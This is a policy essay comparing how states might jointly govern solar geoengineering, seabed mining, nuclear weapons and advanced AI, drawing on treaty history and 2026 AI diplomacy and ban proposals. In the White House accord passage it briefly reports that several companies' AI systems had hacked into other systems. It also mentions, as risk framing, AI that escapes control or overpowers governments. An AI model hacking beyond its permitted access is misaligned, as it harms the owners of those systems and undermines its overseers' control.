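Middle powers have most influence over what a leading state sells to them or buys from them. If they set common safety conditions for AI services, a company would have to meet those conditions or lose several rich markets at once. They have much less influence over a system that a company or an army uses only at home. To affect such a system, they would have to withhold chipmaking equipment or memory chips. In the American case, they would be withholding these from a country that protects them. A joint refusal would make it harder for the United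 States to punish one of them alone, but they would still depend on American protection.

Countries that control a scarce input could also bargain for a say. Scher and colleagues expect that countries with "specific leverage over AI development" might join the executive council, so the Netherlands or South Korea could perhaps trade that control for a veto.

Weaker states can pressure strong ones by acting as well as by refusing. *A Scenario of Solar Geoengineering Governance* (Schenuit, Gilligan and Viswamohanan, 2021) imagines that countries vulnerable to climate change start cooling the planet themselves, and a bloc of great powers has to decide how to respond.

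### When the strong decide for everyone

One objection to both kinds of coalition is that powerful states would impose their own preferences and call the result cooperation. The United States and China produce over 40% of the world's output but have only about a fifth of its people, so they need few partners to pass Ricke's threshold if power is measured by output, and many more if it is measured by population. Ricke thought population was a fairer measure than output but not a more realistic one.

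The objection applies very strongly to a cooling coalition that admits only states with similar wishes, because its members choose the temperature that suits them and the people harmed by that choice cannot opt out.

This objection is weaker against the proposed ban on superintelligence, because the ban would restrict the two countries leading it more than most others. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead in AI. Both countries would have to stop training AI at a scale that few others have reached. If Scher and colleagues are right about the danger, the ban would also protect people in countries that never joined.

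A country that agreed with the limits could still object to who administers them. A Brazilian laboratory would need American and Chinese approval for a medium-sized training run, but Brazilian inspectors would have no say over a run in California. India made a similar complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty and did not join. Scher and colleagues defend a small council, arguing that it can change the rules quickly. Adding Brazil or India to the council would answer part of the complaint but give another government the power to block an inspection.

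## The case for global governance and the case against it

India's complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty would apply to any small group that made rules for the rest of the world. The usual answer is global governance, which can mean anything from a duty to warn other countries to a world body that can refuse permission. In every version, the affected states get some part in the decision.

The argument for it has four premises:

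1. The technology seriously affects people everywhere.
2. One government or company can impose those effects on everyone else.
3. Nobody can properly undo the harm or compensate for it afterwards.
4. People whom a decision seriously affects have a claim to a say in it.

Supporters conclude that the affected states should decide jointly whether anyone may go ahead. But states can have a say without sharing in the decision. In the *Lac Lanoux* arbitration, France had to listen to Spain's objections and could then build anyway. Supporters therefore also have to show that deciding jointly would produce better results than letting one government decide after hearing the others, and most objections are to that claim.

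Political philosophers call the last premise the all-affected principle. Taken literally, it covers far too much. American interest rates affect borrowers in Kenya, yet hardly anyone thinks Kenyans should vote on them. The principle is easier to defend if it covers only effects that are grave, unavoidable and irreversible.

The argument that affected people should have a say also applies to inaction. If people who might lose their rain because of a cooling programme should have a say in it, so should people who might die of heat without it. The argument supports deciding together, but it does not show that the joint decision should be to reject the programme.

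### How far the premises hold

| | Effects reach everyone | One actor can impose them | Later remedies are weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Solar geoengineering** | Yes | Not yet, and later perhaps only the strongest states | Yes, although the particles fall out within a year or two |
| **Deep-seabed mining** | Mostly no, but other states lose part of a shared resource | Yes, at each site | Yes for the seabed, less so for lost revenue |
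| **Nuclear programmes** | Mainly rivals and neighbours, unless there is a war | Yes | Yes once somebody uses a bomb |
| **Advanced AI** | Yes if developers lose control, otherwise unevenly | Only a few developers can | Yes if a dangerous system spreads or escapes control |

The argument fits solar geoengineering best. In seabed mining, other governments' claim to a say depends more on ownership than on physical harm, because the Law of the Sea Convention gives its members a share in the minerals. The damage does last, though. In 1979 a test machine scraped up nodules in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, and scientists who returned more than 40 years later could still see its tracks.

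The principle that governments affected by a technology should have a say in it works badly for nuclear weapons, because a rival could claim a say over the weapon meant to deter it and would always vote no. States have limited these weapons through bargains that give each side something, such as help with nuclear power in return for inspections, rather than by voting on each programme.

The argument for global governance covers AI projects that could plausibly escape control or give their owners power over everyone else. A system that answers customers' questions is excluded because it does not threaten everyone. Governments disagree about which projects pose these risks.

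### Whether everyone must agree

When every state has to consent, any one of them can block a rule or demand concessions for accepting it. If each of the UN's 193 members independently had only a 1% chance of refusing a proposal, all of them would accept it about one time in seven. Governments discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years at UN talks that work by consensus. In November 2026 they agreed to start drawing up rules but did not agree on whether the rules would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026).

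A joint decision need not be unanimous. In October 1996, after consensus talks on landmines had produced only weak limits, Canada invited the governments that wanted a full ban to negotiate one without the rest. They signed a treaty 14 months later. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets two-thirds of its parties tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, provided they include majorities of both the developing and the industrialised parties. The new limits bind even those that voted against them, a rule states accepted when they joined.

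With majority voting, states argue over how to count the votes. *Towards a Non-Use Regime on Solar Geoengineering* (Gupta, Biermann and colleagues, 2024) compares several methods. If each country had one vote, developing countries would hold about 130 of some 190 votes, just enough for a two-thirds majority if they all voted together. Some supporters of geoengineering research doubt that the United States would obey such a majority, and they would leave binding decisions to a few powerful countries. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund give more votes to states that pay more, but no international body gives extra votes to the countries most vulnerable to harm.

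Gupta and colleagues conclude that no voting system for running a cooling programme would satisfy the United States, the European Union and most of the global South. They think one country, one vote could work for a ban. A ban is simpler to decide on, because states that cool the planet must agree on how much to cool it and keep agreeing for decades. But a ban also affects temperature, so other countries would be choosing the climate of any country that wanted cooling. The United States could also ignore a vote for a ban as easily as any other vote.

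### Useful technologies and powerful institutions

Common rules may also stop people from developing something useful. Scientists ran 13 iron-fertilisation experiments in the open ocean between 1993 and 2009, and none in the decade after that. The 2008 resolution on dumping at sea expressly allowed such research, but permission had become harder to get. In January 2009 the German government delayed a German-Indian expedition, already at sea, so that reviewers could check its plans. The rules only partly explain why the experiments stopped, since they had stored less carbon than some scientists had hoped.

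Gupta and colleagues reply that chemists and drug companies have flourished despite the bans on chemical and biological weapons. Those bans depend partly on purpose, so a laboratory may study a poison to find an antidote. Good purposes are much harder to separate from bad ones when a technology's developers cannot be sure how the finished product will behave, so people who fear superintelligence want to limit capabilities as well as uses.

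A global body might also abuse its power. In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council put the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi on a list of people linked to al-Qaeda, and governments froze his money without showing him the evidence. He could not sue the Council. In 2008 the European Union's highest court annulled the European measure against him because it had violated his right to a hearing. The Council then created an ombudsperson to review such cases, and Kadi came off the list in 2012.

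A defender of global governance can answer that the abuse came to light and the Council changed its procedure. But the Council did so largely because an independent court outside the UN had the power to resist it. A body that only inspected AI companies would leave such courts in place, but one with sole control of the most capable AI would be far more dangerous, because whoever captured it might no longer need to obey a court.

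### Whether cheating would show

States may refuse to give up a technology if they think their rivals will secretly keep it. This objection is weaker when the technology leaves traces that others can detect. In 2018 scientists reported that CFC-11, a gas that the Montreal Protocol had banned from 2010, was disappearing from the air more slowly than expected. Researchers used air measurements to trace much of the extra gas to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

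A large cooling programme would also be easy to detect, because its particles would be visible to satellites, although a few balloons would not. Mining ships have to stay over their site for weeks. AI is much harder to monitor because a data centre looks the same from outside whatever its chips are doing.

Inspections help only if governments are willing to ask for them. A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection of a suspected site in another member state at short notice, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council votes to stop it. Yet no member made such a demand in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may have feared the embarrassment of finding nothing, or being inspected in return.

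### The countries that moved first on the ozone layer

National action has sometimes led to good common rules, so waiting for everyone to agree can be a mistake. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone in the stratosphere. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978. Sweden, Canada and Norway brought in similar bans within a few years.

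These bans removed a large share of American CFC use and showed that manufacturers could switch to other propellants cheaply. But the use of CFCs in refrigerators, foams and solvents kept growing, and manufacturers elsewhere kept using them. When international talks began, the countries with bans proposed a worldwide ban on CFC spray cans. The European Community proposed a cap on production capacity that its own companies had not yet reached. Each side wanted a rule it already met, and the 1985 ozone convention contained no limits on CFCs.

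Governments agreed to limit CFCs only after scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica and DuPont, the largest producer, had come out in favour of international limits. In 1987 they agreed in Montreal to halve consumption, and they later agreed to end it. The early national bans probably helped, because governments and companies already under restrictions wanted their competitors to face the same ones. But the bans were not enough by themselves, and for some years they hardened the disagreement.

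These examples also don't support going ahead with a technology over other countries' objections. A government that stops its own companies from selling spray cans puts nobody abroad in danger. Canada's Arctic law of 1970 is a closer parallel, because other governments objected to it. Canada claimed the power to police pollution from ships up to 100 nautical miles from its Arctic coast. The United States protested, and Canada excluded the subject from its acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction. Twelve years later, the Law of the Sea Convention gave coastal states special powers to control pollution in ice-covered waters. But Canada was also restricting a danger, so neither example shows that good rules tend to follow when a country creates a danger.

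### Four ways to share the decision

A moratorium forbids an activity until states meet some condition. It is easiest to agree on before anyone has built an industry, and it leaves few details to settle. Its weakness is the condition for ending it. If states require proof of safety that only full-scale use could supply, the moratorium is permanent in practice. The 1991 protocol that bans mining in Antarctica leaves the question open while protecting the continent from an impatient majority. From 2048 onwards, any state with a vote on Antarctic affairs can call a conference to review the ban, but the parties cannot lift it unless binding rules on mining are in force.

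A licensing body judges each project separately. States negotiated one for Antarctic mining in 1988, but France and Australia refused to join, and a mining ban replaced it. Licensing suits activities with separate sites and applicants, such as seabed mines or large AI training runs. It suits planetary cooling less well, because every project would affect the same global temperature. A licensing body can also come to depend on the industry it oversees, as critics fear with the International Seabed Authority (ISA), which would collect royalties from the mines it approves.

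A duty to notify is much less demanding for states. Canada and the United States agreed in 1975 to tell each other about attempts to change the weather. Governments adopted a treaty on early warning of nuclear accidents only five months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. Gupta and colleagues suggest an international clearing house where states would report research on solar geoengineering. Such duties reduce the risk that one country mistakes another's experiment for something worse, but they don't prevent a government from going ahead once it has given notice.

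Finally, the few capable states can agree among themselves and invite others afterwards. This is the quickest way to restrain the actors who matter most, but it gives everyone else the least influence. American, Soviet and British negotiators finished the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere in under two weeks. More than 100 countries joined, but France and China, which wanted to go on testing, did not.

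Governments can combine these designs. For solar geoengineering, they would give up little now by agreeing to notification and a moratorium on large releases, because nobody is ready to deploy. For AI, an agreement among the leading states probably has to come first, because a universal treaty that they rejected would mainly restrain countries that are not close to building the most dangerous systems.

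### What earlier restrictions achieved

| Measure | Binding? | Who stayed out | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ozone protocol, 1987** | Yes | In the end, nobody | Production of CFCs almost ended |
| **Antarctic mining ban, 1991** | Yes | No state with a vote on Antarctic affairs | No mining |
| **Landmine ban, 1997** | Yes | China, India, Russia, the United States and others | Members destroyed tens of millions of stored mines |
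| **Ocean fertilisation resolution, 2008** | No | States outside the dumping treaties | Hardly any new releases |
| **Biodiversity decision on geoengineering, 2010** | No | The United States | Small tests continued |
| **London Protocol amendment, 2013** | Not in force by early 2024 | Most of the protocol's parties | A few countries changed their own laws |

The binding measures achieved more, but they addressed easier problems. Companies found substitutes for CFCs, and nobody was ready to mine Antarctica. Governments tend to ban what they can do without, so the success of past bans does not show that a ban would hold for a technology that a leader thought essential.

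The landmine ban faced more resistance. Gupta and colleagues argue that it shaped American policy even though the United States never joined. In 2014 President Barack Obama did limit American use of landmines to the Korean peninsula. President Trump lifted that limit in 2020, President Biden restored it in 2022, and in 2024 Biden sent mines to Ukraine. Five European members that border Russia then left the treaty because they feared an invasion. A ban can influence countries that never join, but fear of a rival can undo that influence and lead members to leave.

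In 2010, the parties to the biodiversity convention asked governments to hold geoengineering back until the science was adequate, with an exception for small studies "in a controlled setting". In 2016 they noted that very few governments had reported what they were doing to comply. Mexico later cited the decision against the startup Make Sunsets. Britain is also a party, and its research agency ARIA announced funding in 2025 for small outdoor experiments, which shows how much room the exception may leave. Nobody has attempted large-scale cooling since 2010, but that doesn't show the decision worked, because nobody had the means to try.

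The 2013 amendment to the London Protocol would make the limits on ocean fertilisation binding, and states could extend it to other kinds of marine geoengineering by adding them to an annex instead of negotiating a new treaty. Gupta and colleagues counted six acceptances as of February 2024, out of the more than 30 it needs. At that rate, it would take about another half-century to enter into force. Parties may see little reason to spend parliamentary time on an activity that hardly anyone is trying to carry out, so the delay does not mean that most of them want to fertilise the ocean.

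The proposed Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement would go much further. Its supporters argue that current international institutions cannot govern planetary cooling fairly or effectively. They ask governments to stop funding development of the technology, ban outdoor experiments, refuse patents, not deploy technology that others develop, and oppose its acceptance as a policy option in international bodies. By 2024, more than 490 academics and 1,900 civil-society organisations had supported the call, according to Gupta and colleagues. African environment ministers called for a non-use mechanism in 2023. Neither call is legally binding on states. A ban on public funding would not have affected Stardust, which is privately funded, though a refusal to grant patents might have discouraged its investors.

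### What governments and companies said about AI in 2026

By mid-September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for an AI slowdown, with the backing of Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) described these calls as new commitments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. The proposal has no legal force unless Congress passes it.

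According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. The charge is plausible for expensive audits, which a large company can afford more easily than a small competitor. It is weaker for a delay on the most capable models, which would mainly slow the leading companies.

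At the United Nations on 21 September, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before releasing a model, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They asked UN members only to "explore" an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance, and convene states when AI reached certain levels of capability. Signing created no duties, though such an institution might create some. The signatories included Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore, but not the United States or China. The Netherlands, which also signed, is one of the few signatories with real power over the supply of chips.

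Two days later the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, briefed the Security Council. Amodei said that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" (AsiaOne, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). According to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), the company heads asked for international cooperation and common testing standards, while Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Singapore meanwhile proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Such a convention usually sets general aims and leaves the limits for later, as the ozone convention did in 1985.

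Trump preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September he and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, not only for systems far beyond human ability. The one-page accord sets out four layers of checks, including reviews by outsiders and supervision by independent boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The companies also promised to work to keep their systems from hacking into others, after several had done so. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

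In December 2026 the White House said that the companies had agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline makes a broken promise easier to spot. American regulators can also act against companies that deceive the public, so a company that falsely claims to have kept its promise might face legal consequences. But the accord gives foreign governments nothing to enforce.

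### "Joint guardrails" between the United States and China

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington from 23 to 25 September. China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue, with an exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Both governments announced these steps, but ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) found few details in the Chinese statement and no major breakthrough at the summit. The channel is a modest version of the notification duty. It could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, as long as the other answers truthfully.

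The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The leaders discussed superintelligence but did not define it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They did not sound close to a common policy. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control.

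The most specific claim came from the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who says in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that both leaders agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work. As Bessent describes it, the agreement doesn't specify how much review is required, so an officer could approve a list of targets in a few seconds or study each one for an hour.

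A spoken promise can bind a state, as French leaders' statements about nuclear testing did in 1974. But the International Court of Justice held France to those statements because they were clear, public and intended to be binding. Undefined "guardrails" would not meet that test, and Bessent's account of a private conversation probably would not either. The meeting also did not end the competition, as the United States tightened its controls on Chinese access to advanced chips the same week.

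### Proposals to prohibit superintelligence

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, calls for a treaty instead of promises. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) argues that no country benefits from a system that could overpower every government, including the one that built it. The United States would ban superintelligence at home and then lead an agreement under which each member stopped its own developers from building it. Members would deter outsiders with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. Like the more detailed draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the proposal relies on a narrow supply of chips and on data centres that are visible to satellites.

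Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, another campaign group, wants countries to act without waiting for a treaty. His statement calls on every country to license AI companies, make their executives criminally liable for serious harm, halt the development of AI that improves itself, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. These measures would bind companies as soon as one country passed them. They have the same limit as the early bans on spray cans, because a small country can protect its own market but cannot stop a laboratory in California or Beijing.

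Trump opposes a ban because he thinks regulation slows innovation. Amodei shares much of the campaigners' fear but prefers a temporary and conditional slowdown to a general pause. Miotti admits that better algorithms and chips may, within a few years, reduce the necessary resources so much that monitoring a ban becomes impossible. He treats this as a reason to act quickly, but it is equally a reason to doubt that a ban could last unless states also restricted research, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes.

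Miotti also points to nuclear weapons, which nobody has used in war since 1945. But ten countries have built them, including South Africa, which later dismantled its bombs. A ban on superintelligence would have to prevent it from being built at all, because on Miotti's account nobody could control the finished system. His claim that no country has an interest in such a system is the strongest part of the case, since governments that believed it would have little reason to cheat. Miotti acknowledges that most governments do not yet believe it.
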